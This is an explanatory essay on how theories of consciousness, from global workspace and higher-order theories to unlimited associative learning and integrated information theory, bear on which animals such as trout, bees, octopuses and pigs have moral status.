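# Consciousness-Based Arguments for Animal Welfare: How Theories of Consciousness Bear on Which Animals Deserve Moral Concern

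## Why would consciousness decide which animals matter?

According to consciousness-based arguments for animal welfare, an animal matters morally because it has experiences, or because some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. On this view, a person can wrong a dog by kicking it, but not a stone. Philosophers have argued this way since at least the eighteenth century, and several legislatures have now recognized animal sentience in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out that people kill trillions of animals a year for food, research and other purposes. Many of those animals first live in conditions that are cruel if the animals experience them in anything like the way a human would.

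A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes this as having at least some interests that count in their own right, not only because somebody else cares about them. A farmer has good reason to look after both a tractor and a cow, but only the cow is a serious candidate for moral status.

### What "conscious" means here

The word "consciousness" has several senses, and an argument about animals can go wrong by switching between them. The relevant one here is phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used the bat as his example in 1974. He assumed that bats have experiences but doubted that humans could ever know what those experiences are like.

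People also use "conscious" to mean awake, which is different from having experiences. If dogs dream, a dreaming dog has experiences while it is asleep.

Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action. Rats in mazes sometimes pause where the path divides, and recordings from their brains support the idea that they are considering the alternatives before they move. This is evidence of access, but whether the rat has any subjective experience is a further question. Access may still count as evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to fever and influenza, which are different things even though a fever is a reason to suspect influenza.

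Self-awareness is different again, and it comes in degrees. A flying bee has to distinguish the visual motion caused by its own turning from motion in the world. This requires a rudimentary separation of self from surroundings, but not an idea of oneself as an individual with a past and a future. A creature could lack that idea and still be in pain.

Nociception, the detection of damaging stimuli by nerves, is the easiest of these to mistake for experience. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley reported that a frog kept making very similar reflex movements after its spinal cord was cut or large parts of its brain were removed. He reasoned that a frog without a brain could not be conscious, so the movements did not need consciousness. Few have accepted his further conclusion that consciousness never affects behaviour, but the frog's movements are still a reason not to infer pain from a withdrawal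 reflex.

Sentience, finally, is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning ones that feel good or bad. Every sentient creature is therefore conscious, but it is disputed whether every conscious creature is sentient.

### The argument in four steps

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, made "Can they suffer?" the test of moral concern. Harrison (2009), in *Do Animals Feel Pain?*, finds it curious that later writers have treated this as a rhetorical question. It needs an answer, and an answer takes more than a moral principle. Written out, the argument runs:

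1. Ethical premise: every being with property P has moral status.
2. Theory premise: every system of kind K has property P.
3. Empirical premise: this animal is a system of kind K.
4. Conclusion: this animal has moral status.

P might be consciousness, sentience, or something richer. K is whatever a theory of consciousness picks out, such as a particular brain part or way of processing information. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it needs to say which premise is false. We can assess the ethical premise through moral argument, the theory premise through the science and philosophy of mind, and the empirical premise through evidence from anatomy and behaviour.

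In this form, the argument can show that an animal has moral status, but it can't show that an animal lacks it. An animal that is not of kind K might still have P, and a being without P might matter for another reason. This is because the premises give only sufficient conditions. Being a dog is sufficient for being a mammal, but it is not necessary, since cats are mammals too. Excluding an animal would require adding "only" to both general premises: only beings with P have moral status, and only systems of kind K have P. Those claims are much stronger, and a person can be confident that suffering is enough for moral status without knowing whether it is required.

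Whether we conclude that rainbow trout are conscious depends heavily on the theory premise. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, reports that trout have nociceptors and produce their own opioids. Trout injected with acid rubbed the injured area against a surface, but rubbed less after a dose of morphine. Trout injected with salt water did not rub. James Rose has argued that fish are nonetheless incapable of experience because they lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Bjorn Merker's rival proposal, which DeGrazia describes as influential and controversial, is that the midbrain and thalamus play the crucial role in consciousness in all vertebrates, including humans. The table treats Merker's proposal as a sufficient condition and takes P to be consciousness.

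| Step | With a neocortex requirement | With a midbrain theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical premise | A being has moral status if and only if it is conscious | The same |
| Theory premise | Only animals with a neocortex are conscious | Any animal with a working midbrain and thalamus is conscious |
| Empirical premise | A trout has no neocortex | A trout has a working midbrain and thalamus |
| Conclusion | The trout has no moral status | The trout has moral status |

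Both empirical premises are true, and nobody in the dispute denies them. More evidence about rubbing and morphine cannot settle the question on its own, because a defender of the neocortex requirement can accept all of it and attribute the behavior to nociception without experience. DeGrazia thinks the requirement is unreasonable if some other structure plays the same role, and that the case for sentience in trout and other ray-finned fish is fairly strong.

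### Suffering, or being the subject of a life

Writers on animals have adopted different versions of the ethical premise, and the choice affects what people owe an animal as well as which animals count. Bentham wrote in 1789 that the test is "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" He rejected reason and speech as tests because a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old baby. He thought it wrong to torment animals but saw nothing wrong in killing them for food, because he believed they do not dread death long in advance and are no worse off for being dead.

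Peter Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, developed Bentham's remark into a fuller argument and drew a more radical conclusion, that people ought to stop eating animals. He begins with equality among humans. Because people differ in intelligence and almost everything else, he bases their equality on a moral rule that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them. This rule covers anything that has interests, and Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Kicking a stone doesn't harm its interests, because nothing can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented, because it will suffer. Singer therefore calls sentience "the only defensible boundary" for moral concern, making it both necessary and sufficient.

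There is a strong case that the capacity to suffer is sufficient for having interests that matter morally, because it is hard to see what could justify ignoring an animal's agony while counting a similar human agony. The case that it is necessary is weaker. It relies on comparing a mouse with a stone, which cannot suffer but also perceives nothing, pursues nothing and is not alive. The comparison cannot show which of these differences explains why the stone has no interests.

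Tom Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, bases moral concern on a different ground, which he had first set out two decades earlier. He argues that it is owed to every "subject-of-a-life", a creature that perceives, believes, desires, remembers and anticipates, and whose life can go well or badly for it. Regan holds that all such creatures have equal "inherent value", however clever or happy they are, and that nobody may treat them as resources, even when the benefit to others would be large. He concludes that farming animals and experimenting on them should end altogether, even if the animals are given bigger cages. Equal value is harder to derive from sentience, which seems to come in degrees. *In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) sets out to rebut that objection.

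Regan holds that being a subject-of-a-life is enough for an animal to have inherent value, but he does not say it is necessary. He says that a mentally normal mammal of a year or more certainly qualifies as a subject-of-a-life, without limiting the category to such mammals. He chose that line because it would provoke the least argument, and he thinks there is abundant reason to include birds and that fish may belong as well. Some critics still read him as protecting fewer species than Singer does, since being a subject-of-a-life requires much more than being able to feel pain. One wrote that Regan's subjects-of-a-life were only mammals.

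### Conscious, but feeling nothing good or bad

Bentham and Singer had little need to separate being conscious from being able to suffer, since the horses and mice they wrote about are presumably both. The word "sentientism", which the animal-rights campaigner Richard Ryder introduced, also blurs the two. David Chalmers distinguishes them in *Sentience and Moral Status*. According to consciousness sentientism, exactly the beings that can have experiences have moral status. According to affective sentientism, only those that can have experiences with positive or negative valence do, and all of them do. Both views concern which beings have moral status and leave open what is good for them. A person can hold that only conscious animals have moral status and still think that states other than pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter morally, a position that Veit (2025), in *Animal consciousness*,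 calls moderate sentientism.

The affective view has more adherents, probably because moral claims follow more readily from pleasure and pain than from entirely neutral experience (*Artificial Persons*, 2026). A minority, including Shepherd in *Non-human moral status*, doubts that even consciousness is necessary for moral status.

Chalmers agrees that a capacity for pleasure or suffering is enough for moral status, but he denies that it is required. His counterexample is an imaginary being he calls a philosophical Vulcan, after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. Vulcans perceive, think and act, and they may want to advance science or help their families, but they never feel pleasure, pain, joy or distress. No known human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, partly resembles one because she feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.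 Chalmers thinks killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and roughly as bad as killing a human.

Chalmers supports the intuition by imagining humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that the tiny step from faint feeling to none should remove all moral status. If they matter less, then it seems that real people with muted emotions matter less than passionate people, which he finds obviously false. A defender of the affective view can reply that the last step, though small, may be the point at which things stop being good or bad for the creature at all.

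Declan Smithies takes a similar position in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, but disagrees with Chalmers about Vulcans. He shares the intuition that killing a Vulcan to shorten a commute would be monstrous, but he distrusts it. Bulldozing a rainforest for the same reason would be monstrous too, yet a rainforest has no welfare of its own and matters because of what it does for beings that do. Chalmers replies that his judgement stays the same even if the Vulcan's death affects nobody else. Smithies then offers a less human-looking case, the Blob, which drifts on the ocean floor having sensations and simple thoughts such as "That is red". The Blob is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Smithies argues that nothing could make its life go better or worse for it, so consciousness alone cannot be enough for moral status. Chalmers is confident that conscious thought brings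 moral status, but only inclined to say the same of bare sensation.

Vulcans, unlike the Blob, have goals, and the disagreement ultimately depends on whether unfelt goals give a creature interests. Smithies borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with a brute urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man does not want to hear anything and takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. His urge gives him no reason to act, and success does him no good. Smithies thinks a Vulcan's drive to do science is the same kind of urge on a larger scale. He adds that if motivation by itself amounted to desire, a zombie (a being that functions like a human but has no experience) would have desires too, and consciousness would no longer be necessary for moral status. Chalmers replies that Vulcans differ from the radio man because they judge their goals to be important and act on that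 judgement. Smithies holds that a judgement of value can only pass on reasons that come from elsewhere, and Chalmers responds that the same could be said of mathematical beliefs.

DeGrazia approaches the question about animals by imagining a robot that perceives, remembers and thinks, and does what it was designed to do, but does not care about anything, including its own destruction. He concludes that it has no interests and no moral status. One could admire it as one admires a rainbow, but there would be nothing to sympathise with. If it felt satisfied when it succeeded and frustrated when it failed, it would be sentient and would have moral status. Chalmers would presumably grant moral status even to the uncaring robot, because it has conscious thoughts.

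Some insects might be like the robot. On the evidence DeGrazia had in 2020, bees learned to avoid harmful things but did not clearly protect injured body parts, so he stayed agnostic about whether they feel pain. He was more inclined to believe that they are conscious, following Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who argue that the insect brain builds a single model of the animal moving through space, much as the vertebrate midbrain does. The Vulcan case gives little reason to think that such a bee matters morally. Chalmers says that killing a Vulcan seems so terrible because of its conscious thought and agency, and an insect that merely sees its surroundings is more like the Blob.

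There may be no animals that are conscious but not sentient. DeGrazia guesses that if bees are conscious, they are also sentient, because bees that cared about their aims would have outcompeted bees that did not, and evolution has had something like 100 million years to produce them. This is highly speculative, as he says, because it assumes that feeling adds motivation that an unfelt drive could not. Earlier in the same chapter, he also plays down evolutionary arguments about consciousness as too uncertain to rely on. Chalmers reaches a similar view from the idea that pleasure and pain are among the oldest kinds of experience. If they are right, the choice between the two sentientisms affects the moral status of few animals, but it still changes the evidence researchers need. Evidence that a bee consciously sees its way home would be enough for consciousness sentientism, whereas affective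 sentientism also requires evidence that something can feel good or bad to the bee.

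## What kinds of information processing do theories say consciousness needs?

Many theorists think consciousness requires a certain kind of information processing rather than a particular brain structure. On this view, an animal whose brain looks nothing like ours could be conscious, as long as its brain processes information in the required way. A trout, which has no neocortex, could therefore qualify, though not for someone who thinks consciousness requires a neocortex. Theorists disagree about which kind of processing is required, and their answers range from one that may include fruit flies to one that may exclude newborn babies.

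### Broadcasting across the brain

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s, specialised processors do most of the brain's work in parallel, without producing any experience. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to many of these processors at once. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned this into a claim about neurons, and Zacks and Jablonka (2023) set out the steps in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*.

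Suppose a woman reaches for a glass of lemonade with a wasp on the rim. Her visual system starts to work out the wasp's colours, outline and movement, while other processors deal with her balance and with the conversation at the next table. This activity is local, and most of it soon fades. The signal about the wasp has to outcompete others to spread further. Neurons with long fibres connect distant processors, especially through hubs in the prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex, but inhibition keeps most of these neurons inactive at any moment. If the signal is strong enough, it triggers "ignition", in which a small subset of them suddenly becomes active together and suppresses the rest. Ignition is non-linear, so a slightly stronger signal can produce a response across the whole brain instead of a brief local one. The active neurons then send signals back that strengthen the visual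 processing of the wasp, which in turn helps to keep them active.

While this loop lasts, any system connected to the workspace can use the information. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls the systems that receive it consumer systems. In humans, they include verbal report, planning, reasoning and decision-making. The woman can say "wasp", think about how to get rid of it, and decide to leave the glass alone. But the workspace holds only a few items at a time, so she may miss what the people at the next table are saying.

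The main evidence comes from experiments in which people sometimes see and sometimes miss the same stimulus. In backward masking, an experimenter flashes an image and follows it with another, typically within 50 milliseconds. People report only the second image, yet the first still influences what they do afterwards. In the attentional blink, people often fail to notice a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after a first. Workspace theorists explain this by saying that the first target is still occupying the workspace. Researchers can compare brain activity on trials where people noticed the stimulus with trials where they did not.

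One difference is that the P300, an electrical response about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, shrinks or disappears when people miss the second target. This is what one would expect if the P300 were a sign of ignition, but Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating consciousness*, point out that in other experiments it appears even when people are unaware of the stimulus.

The frontal activity that Dehaene's version of the theory emphasises presents a similar difficulty. Researchers mostly find it when they ask people to report what they see. When they track experience indirectly, for example through pupil size, the activity that goes with awareness is mostly towards the back of the brain. Some of the frontal activity may therefore come from reporting an experience rather than having it, although people who don't have to report may still think about what they saw. Murray and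 colleagues also describe how researchers tested workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure, and found evidence for and against both.

These experiments support the existence of a broadcast mechanism better than they support the claim that all experience depends on it. People would be unable to report any experiences they had outside the workspace, so a participant's sincere report of seeing nothing doesn't rule out such experiences.

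The opposite error is also possible. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, argues that workspaces became common among animals long before any animal had sensations that felt like something, so an animal could have a workspace and no experience. His model is a monkey called Helen, whose primary visual cortex the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had removed. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her and offered treats when she tried to use her eyes, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. After seven years she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Weiskrantz later tested a human patient, DB, who had lost the right half of his visual field after surgery. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when pressed to guess, he could correctly guess an object's location and shape. Weiskrantz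 called this blindsight, and Humphrey thinks most animals perceive everything in roughly this way.

DB is a doubtful example of a workspace without experience. He had nothing to say about the objects until Weiskrantz made him guess, which suggests that the information never properly reached his workspace. If so, a workspace theorist would also expect him to experience nothing. Helen is a better example because she came to use her sight freely, but nobody could ask her what seeing was like.

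If a workspace is enough for consciousness, we still need to know which animals have one. Zacks and Jablonka report that workspace theorists treat primates as conscious and have speculated only a little about other mammals and birds. In his 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, Dehaene wrote that he would not be surprised if all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had evolved the same sort of workspace. His guess is easier to support for mammals, because they share the cortex in which he locates the human workspace. Birds and fish would need to produce a workspace with other tissue.

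Zacks and Jablonka suggest that the fish counterpart of the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory, works as both a memory system and a workspace. Fish have separate networks for perception, movement, value and the memory of events. The fish midbrain combines vision with the other senses and sends the result forward through a relay to the hippocampal counterpart. The proposal rests mainly on comparative anatomy, and recordings from living fish would still be needed to show anything like ignition. Even a fish with such a structure would lack some of the human consumer systems, such as verbal report, and workspace theorists have no agreed way to decide which of these systems an animal can do without.

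### Representing one's own mind

Workspace theorists think the woman is conscious of the wasp because information about it is available throughout her brain. Higher-order theorists think she must represent the wasp and also represent herself as seeing it, and that the second representation makes the seeing conscious. This offers a simple explanation of blindsight, because DB's brain could have represented the object without representing him as seeing it.

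It also makes consciousness much harder for an animal to achieve. A pig looking for acorns only has to represent acorns, trees and perhaps the other pigs. To represent itself as seeing an acorn, it would also have to distinguish the acorn from its perception of it, and perhaps distinguish seeing from smelling or wanting.

Evidence that an animal can represent its own mental states is hard to get. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys choose whether to take a memory test or skip it for a less attractive reward. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests he made them take. The monkeys may have known when they remembered, or a faint memory may have prompted them to skip without their representing it as a memory.

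In *Brute Experience* (1989), the philosopher Peter Carruthers used this kind of theory to argue that the pains of nearly all animals, and perhaps all, are unfelt and make no direct claim on our sympathy. He described a driver who steers round a parked vehicle while thinking about something else and afterwards doesn't remember it. The driver must have seen the vehicle, since he avoided it, but Carruthers thought that seeing it had felt like nothing. He concluded that an experience is conscious only if its owner can consciously think about it, and he thought that very few animals, if any, could think about their own mental states. Carruthers has since given up the theory and now favours a version of global workspace theory.

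The driver may have seen the vehicle consciously and forgotten it within seconds, in which case the example shows only a failure of memory. Some critics also object to higher-order theories because the theories appear to rule out consciousness in so many species, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This objection is reasonable for anyone who is more confident that dogs feel pain than that any theory of consciousness is true. But someone who rejects theories for this reason can't then treat the remaining theory as independent evidence that dogs feel pain.

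Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on how rats respond to threats, defends a higher-order theory that allows for grades of consciousness. He distinguishes autonoetic ("self-knowing"), noetic ("knowing") and anoetic ("non-knowing") consciousness. A person with autonoetic consciousness can experience a snakebite as something that happened to them, and dread the next one. Noetic consciousness is enough to be aware of the snake as dangerous. Anoetic consciousness is feeling without knowledge of what the feeling is about. LeDoux suspects that the autonoetic kind may be unique to humans, but he allows that other mammals could have simpler kinds.

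On this view, a rat could feel something without conceiving of itself as a creature with a past. If that feeling can be unpleasant, it is enough for affective sentientism, which does not require a sense of self. LeDoux would not accept the rat's behaviour as proof of feeling, though. He argues that a "defensive survival circuit", separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience, controls much of what people call a fear response in humans and other mammals. When a rat freezes at a warning tone, its circuit is working, but the rat may or may not be afraid. LeDoux treats verbal report, which rats cannot give, as the best evidence of consciousness.

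Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, excludes more animals than LeDoux does. In a 2014 Facebook post, he argued that a pig grunting in satisfaction lacks most of what it would take for there to be somebody who enjoys it, so it isn't enjoying a simpler version of human pleasure. He compared this with a simple artificial neural network. When the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, and few people think this hurts. Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't hurt because the network has no "inner listener", a part of the system that models the system itself and can represent something as happening to it. He believes the same simple algorithm would feel like something if it ran on top of a reflective self-model. A pig has algorithms similar to those behind human emotions, but he thinks it probably lacks the self-model.

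The step from the network to the inner listener is the weak point. A simple network also lacks a body, a memory of events, a workspace, and any means of combining sight with sound. The comparison can't show which of these absences explains why the network feels nothing. The LessWrong post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness* similarly lists several other things that human brains do, such as predicting their own inputs and modelling the world, and asks why self-modelling alone should produce experience. Its author gives Yudkowsky's theory about a 15 percent chance of being right.

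A commenter called Nate replied with a reconstruction of how Yudkowsky might have reached his view. The method is to ask what causes people to talk about consciousness, rather than what consciousness is, and to try to work out an algorithm that would make the same claims for the same reasons. One then checks whether chickens show the other effects that such an algorithm should have. This is a sensible way to study a confusing subject, but Yudkowsky's confidence depends on a long list of components that, according to Nate, he has not named, so nobody else can check it. Nate suggests the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection, as a decent proxy for one item on the list. Some fish have passed a version of this test, according to research that Murray and colleagues cite. Nate also accepts that explaining why humans talk about their experiences would not show that a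 creature that can't talk has none.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, by the blogger Rival Voices, compares Yudkowsky's view to a refrigerator light. Most people assume that experience is like a light that stays on whether or not anyone opens the door, but for Yudkowsky, opening the door turns it on. Rival Voices also says that Yudkowsky treats phenomenal and access consciousness as the same thing. That isn't quite right, because access in Ned Block's sense doesn't require a self-model. A rat that pauses in a maze to consider its options has some access to information, but Yudkowsky would still ask whether it represents itself as considering them. Rival Voices also describes the view as a higher-order theory, which fits better.

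Human infants are the most serious problem for all these views. Newborns presumably can't represent their own mental states, so a demanding higher-order theory implies that they feel no pain when a doctor pricks their heels. Most people would reject the theory rather than accept this.

Yudkowsky accepts the implication. He has said that he would be more shocked to learn that a newborn was sentient than that a cow was, and that it wouldn't greatly surprise him if children developed inner listeners at around six. Many adults, however, remember being younger than that. He could reply that a brain may store a memory without any experience, and that the person first experiences it when recalling it later, but this makes the theory very hard to test. He would still strongly oppose causing a newborn pain, because it might do harm in "future sentient-moments". That is a good reason to protect a baby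 who will grow up, but it doesn't apply to a baby who will die within days, or to a pig, which in his view never becomes sentient.

Other higher-order theorists make the requirement easier to meet. David Rosenthal, for instance, argues that the higher-order thought can be very simple and need not involve a sophisticated concept of the mind. Infants might then qualify, but many animals probably would too. It is difficult to find a version that a two-day-old baby meets and an adult pig does not without adding a condition about species or about what the baby will become, and neither condition describes how the baby's brain processes information now.

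### Learning without a fixed limit

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka try to avoid choosing between theories. They look for an ability that requires enough brain processing to make an animal conscious on almost any account. Their candidate is "unlimited associative learning", an open-ended capacity to learn associations. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) explain the idea by comparing it with research on the origin of life.

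Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but they broadly agree on a set of capacities that together suffice for life, such as metabolism, a boundary, stored information and reproduction. The chemist Tibor Gánti and others proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to form lineages that vary in an open-ended way, as a single sign that a system has the whole set. DNA makes this possible. Unlimited heredity serves as a "transition marker" because wherever it has evolved, the transition from non-life to life must already be complete. Viruses also have it, and many biologists don't consider them alive, but viruses can copy themselves only inside living hosts, so they could never have existed in a world without life.

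Birch and colleagues list eight hallmarks of consciousness: a minimal form of global broadcast, binding features into whole objects, selective attention, representing the world and one's body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting through a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. They do not say that any of these is necessary. They made the list long so that people with different theories could agree that a living animal with all eight is conscious. Yudkowsky would presumably not agree, because the list does not include his kind of self-model.

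The marker has to be something that requires all eight and that many animals can do. Language might require all eight, but it would identify only humans as conscious. Ordinary associative learning requires too little. Birch cites evidence that both a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain and a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. Unlimited associative learning adds five abilities, which the table illustrates with an imaginary bird.

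| Ability | What the animal can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | The significance of a combination of features | The bird avoids insects that are striped and buzz, but eats ones that only buzz or are only striped |
| Novel stimuli | The significance of something with no inborn or previously learned meaning | It learns to avoid an insect that is new to its species |
| Second-order conditioning | New associations that build on learned ones | Having learned to avoid the insect, it avoids a tree where the insect gathers |
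| Trace conditioning | A link between two events with a gap between them | It connects a sting with a buzz that stopped several seconds earlier |
| Revaluation | A rapid change in how good or bad something is | It stops visiting a bush after the berries make it ill |

Birch and colleagues argue that these abilities depend on one another in real environments and together require all the hallmarks. To learn about a striped, buzzing insect, the bird has to bind sight and sound and pick the insect out from its background. It has to retain information over time to learn about a buzz that has already stopped. To learn the results of its own actions, it has to distinguish the effects of moving its head from movements in the world.

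An experiment with octopuses shows what evidence researchers look for and how easily it can fall short. Experimenters shocked octopuses until the animals stopped attacking a red ball, but they still approached white balls. Ginsburg and Jablonka took this as learning about a compound stimulus, since the octopuses seemed to respond to a particular combination of brightness and shape. *Designing Brains for Pain* disputes this, citing other researchers who traced the circuit behind such learning and found that it fitted "a simple feed-forward model", in which signals pass one way only and nothing broadcasts them back.

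The comparison between the balls is also weak evidence of compound learning. Both were the same shape, so an octopus that had learned to avoid anything as dark as the red ball would have behaved the same way. A better test would include an object of another shape that was as dark as the red ball. If the octopus attacked that object and the white ball but left the red ball alone, it would have learned about the combination of shape and brightness. Even then, it would have shown only one of the five abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument requires.

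*Designing Brains for Pain* also objects that nobody has shown that complex learning requires feeling. Research on humans makes this a serious worry. In experiments cited in a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, people learned to fear images they had not consciously seen. Ginsburg and Jablonka already accept that simple conditioning like this can occur without consciousness. But if people could also manage the five abilities with images they were unaware of, those abilities would be much harder to treat as a sign of experience in a bee.

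Birch and colleagues apply the marker only to learning that evolved in living things, which excludes artificial systems. A computer program could perhaps learn without limit while lacking most of the hallmarks, but they argue that it could not exist unless conscious designers had evolved first. They compare such a program to a virus, which depends on living things but is not usually considered alive.

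Based on published research on learning, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that three groups have the marker: most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and the octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Evaluation is one of the hallmarks, so these animals would probably have experiences that feel good or bad, and an affective sentientist could accept them too. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right, consciousness evolved three times, and in vertebrates no later than the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. They think that sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes lack the marker, though researchers have studied few of the many species of molluscs and worms. An animal without the marker may still be conscious, because the marker is meant only to identify conscious animals, not to rule any out.

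Even for the animals that seem to pass, the evidence is incomplete. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compounds, but in separate experiments. In honey bees and fruit flies, the experiments on compounds used sights and those on second-order conditioning used smells, so an insect might have two limited learning systems, one for each sense, neither with all five abilities. The trace conditioning experiments on these insects also used smells, and it is hard to know whether a smell has gone by the time the reward or shock arrives. As far as Birch and colleagues knew in 2020, nobody had tested any animal for second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

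## Does the wiring of a network decide whether it is conscious?

Ginsburg and Jablonka look for signs of consciousness in what an animal can learn. According to two other theories, behaviour cannot settle whether an animal is conscious, because two networks can respond identically to every input and yet differ in whether they are conscious, depending on how their units affect one another. If these theories are right, researchers who want to know whether a bee has experiences should study the connections in its brain, because its behaviour is only indirect evidence of them.

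### Signals that loop back

In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, while in a recurrent network, some signals loop back, so a unit can influence the units that influence it. One brain can contain both. For example, some researchers describe a feedforward circuit behind octopus learning, but the rest of the octopus's brain could still contain loops.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that looping signals in the brain are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. When someone looks at an object, a first wave of activity sweeps from the lower visual areas of the brain to the higher ones. Lamme holds that this wave produces no experience. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back and these interact with the neurons that the first wave activated. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019)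 summarises this theory before arguing against it.

The evidence includes experiments in which people look at a figure against a background. When they see the figure, feedback from higher areas raises activity in the primary visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds. This rise is absent when a mask hides the figure, and under anaesthesia. These results are reasonable evidence that feedback accompanies seeing in brains like ours, but weaker evidence that feedback is enough for seeing, because anaesthesia changes much else in the brain and information about a seen figure can also reach the global workspace.

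Lamme's condition is easier for an animal to meet than the workspace condition. A loop between two visual areas would be enough, even if the signal never reached any system for planning or reporting. Taken literally, though, the theory also implies that two neurons that only excite each other are conscious. A defender has to say how much looping is needed and of what kind, and integrated information theory offers a way to quantify this.

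### From experience to phi

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. He starts by listing the features that he thinks every possible experience must have, then asks what a physical system must be like to account for them. Most theorists instead start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. The table follows the version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022).

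| Axiom about experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| It exists | The system's units have causes and effects |
| It exists for whoever has it | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| It is specific | The system's present state picks out a particular past state and a particular future state |
| It is a single whole | Any way of dividing the system weakens its hold on its own past and future |
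| It has definite borders | Among sets of units that overlap, only the one that is hardest to divide qualifies |
| It has structure | Groups of units inside the system have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) illustrate the fourth axiom with the word "HONEYMOON" on a blank page. A reader sees one word, and that experience is not the sum of an experience of "HONEY" and an experience of "MOON".

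Most of the axioms in the left column are hard to deny. The most likely exception is the one about borders, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider reasonable but not obvious from introspection. The step from the left column to the right is much easier to reject. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, point out that someone can accept that experience is unified and still doubt that unity requires physical feedback.

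The theory is based on cause-effect power, the ability to affect and be affected. Suppose an experimenter could switch each unit in a network on or off, put the network in every possible state, and record what it does next. The result would be a table giving the probability of each next state, and the theory uses no other information about the network. Because the table includes states the network is not currently in, a silent neuron can contribute to consciousness because of what it would have done had it fired.

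To test whether a network is a single system, the experimenter divides it into parts and replaces the signals that pass from one part to another with random noise. She then measures how much less the network's present state determines its past and future. She repeats this for every possible division and keeps the one that makes the least difference. If any division makes no difference, the network is not a single system.

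A network of two units, A and B, illustrates the idea. Each unit is either on or off, so the pair has four possible states. If A copies B and B copies A at every step, the present state determines the next one exactly, and the pair carries 2 bits from one moment to the next. If a coin toss replaces the signal from B to A, A's next state becomes random while B still copies A, and 1 bit is lost. Cutting the other direction also loses 1 bit, so the smallest loss is 1 bit.

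Now suppose that A feeds B, B sends nothing back, and outside noise sets A's state. A's present state still fixes B's next state, so the pair carries 1 bit. Cutting from A to B loses that bit, but cutting from B to A loses nothing because there is no connection in that direction.

| Network | Bits carried | Loss from cutting A to B | Loss from cutting B to A | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
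| A and B copy each other | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A feeds B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning gives zero for every feedforward network, however large, because signals travel through it in only one direction. Requiring influence in both directions makes some sense, since a unit that the rest of the system can't affect is more like an input to the system than a part of it.

This measure is simplified. The current version of the theory considers the network's current state instead of averaging over all states. If the intact network brings about its most strongly specified next state with probability p, and the cut network does so with probability q, the loss is p × log2(p/q). For a one-way cut in the copying pair, p is 1 and q is one half, so the loss is again 1. The current version calculates the loss for both causes and effects and takes the lower result. It chooses the cut by comparing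 each loss with the largest loss that such a cut could produce. The pair's final score therefore need not be 1, but a system without connections running both ways still scores zero.

The current version also has two quantities called phi. Lower-case phi measures how hard a set of units is to divide, which determines which units belong to a conscious system. Capital Phi adds up the causes, effects and overlaps inside that system, and theorists identify it with the amount of consciousness. The two do not always rise and fall together. Albantakis and colleagues compared networks of six units each. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it forms a single system, but its capital Phi is 7.65, compared with 6,747 for a lattice of varied, overlapping connections.

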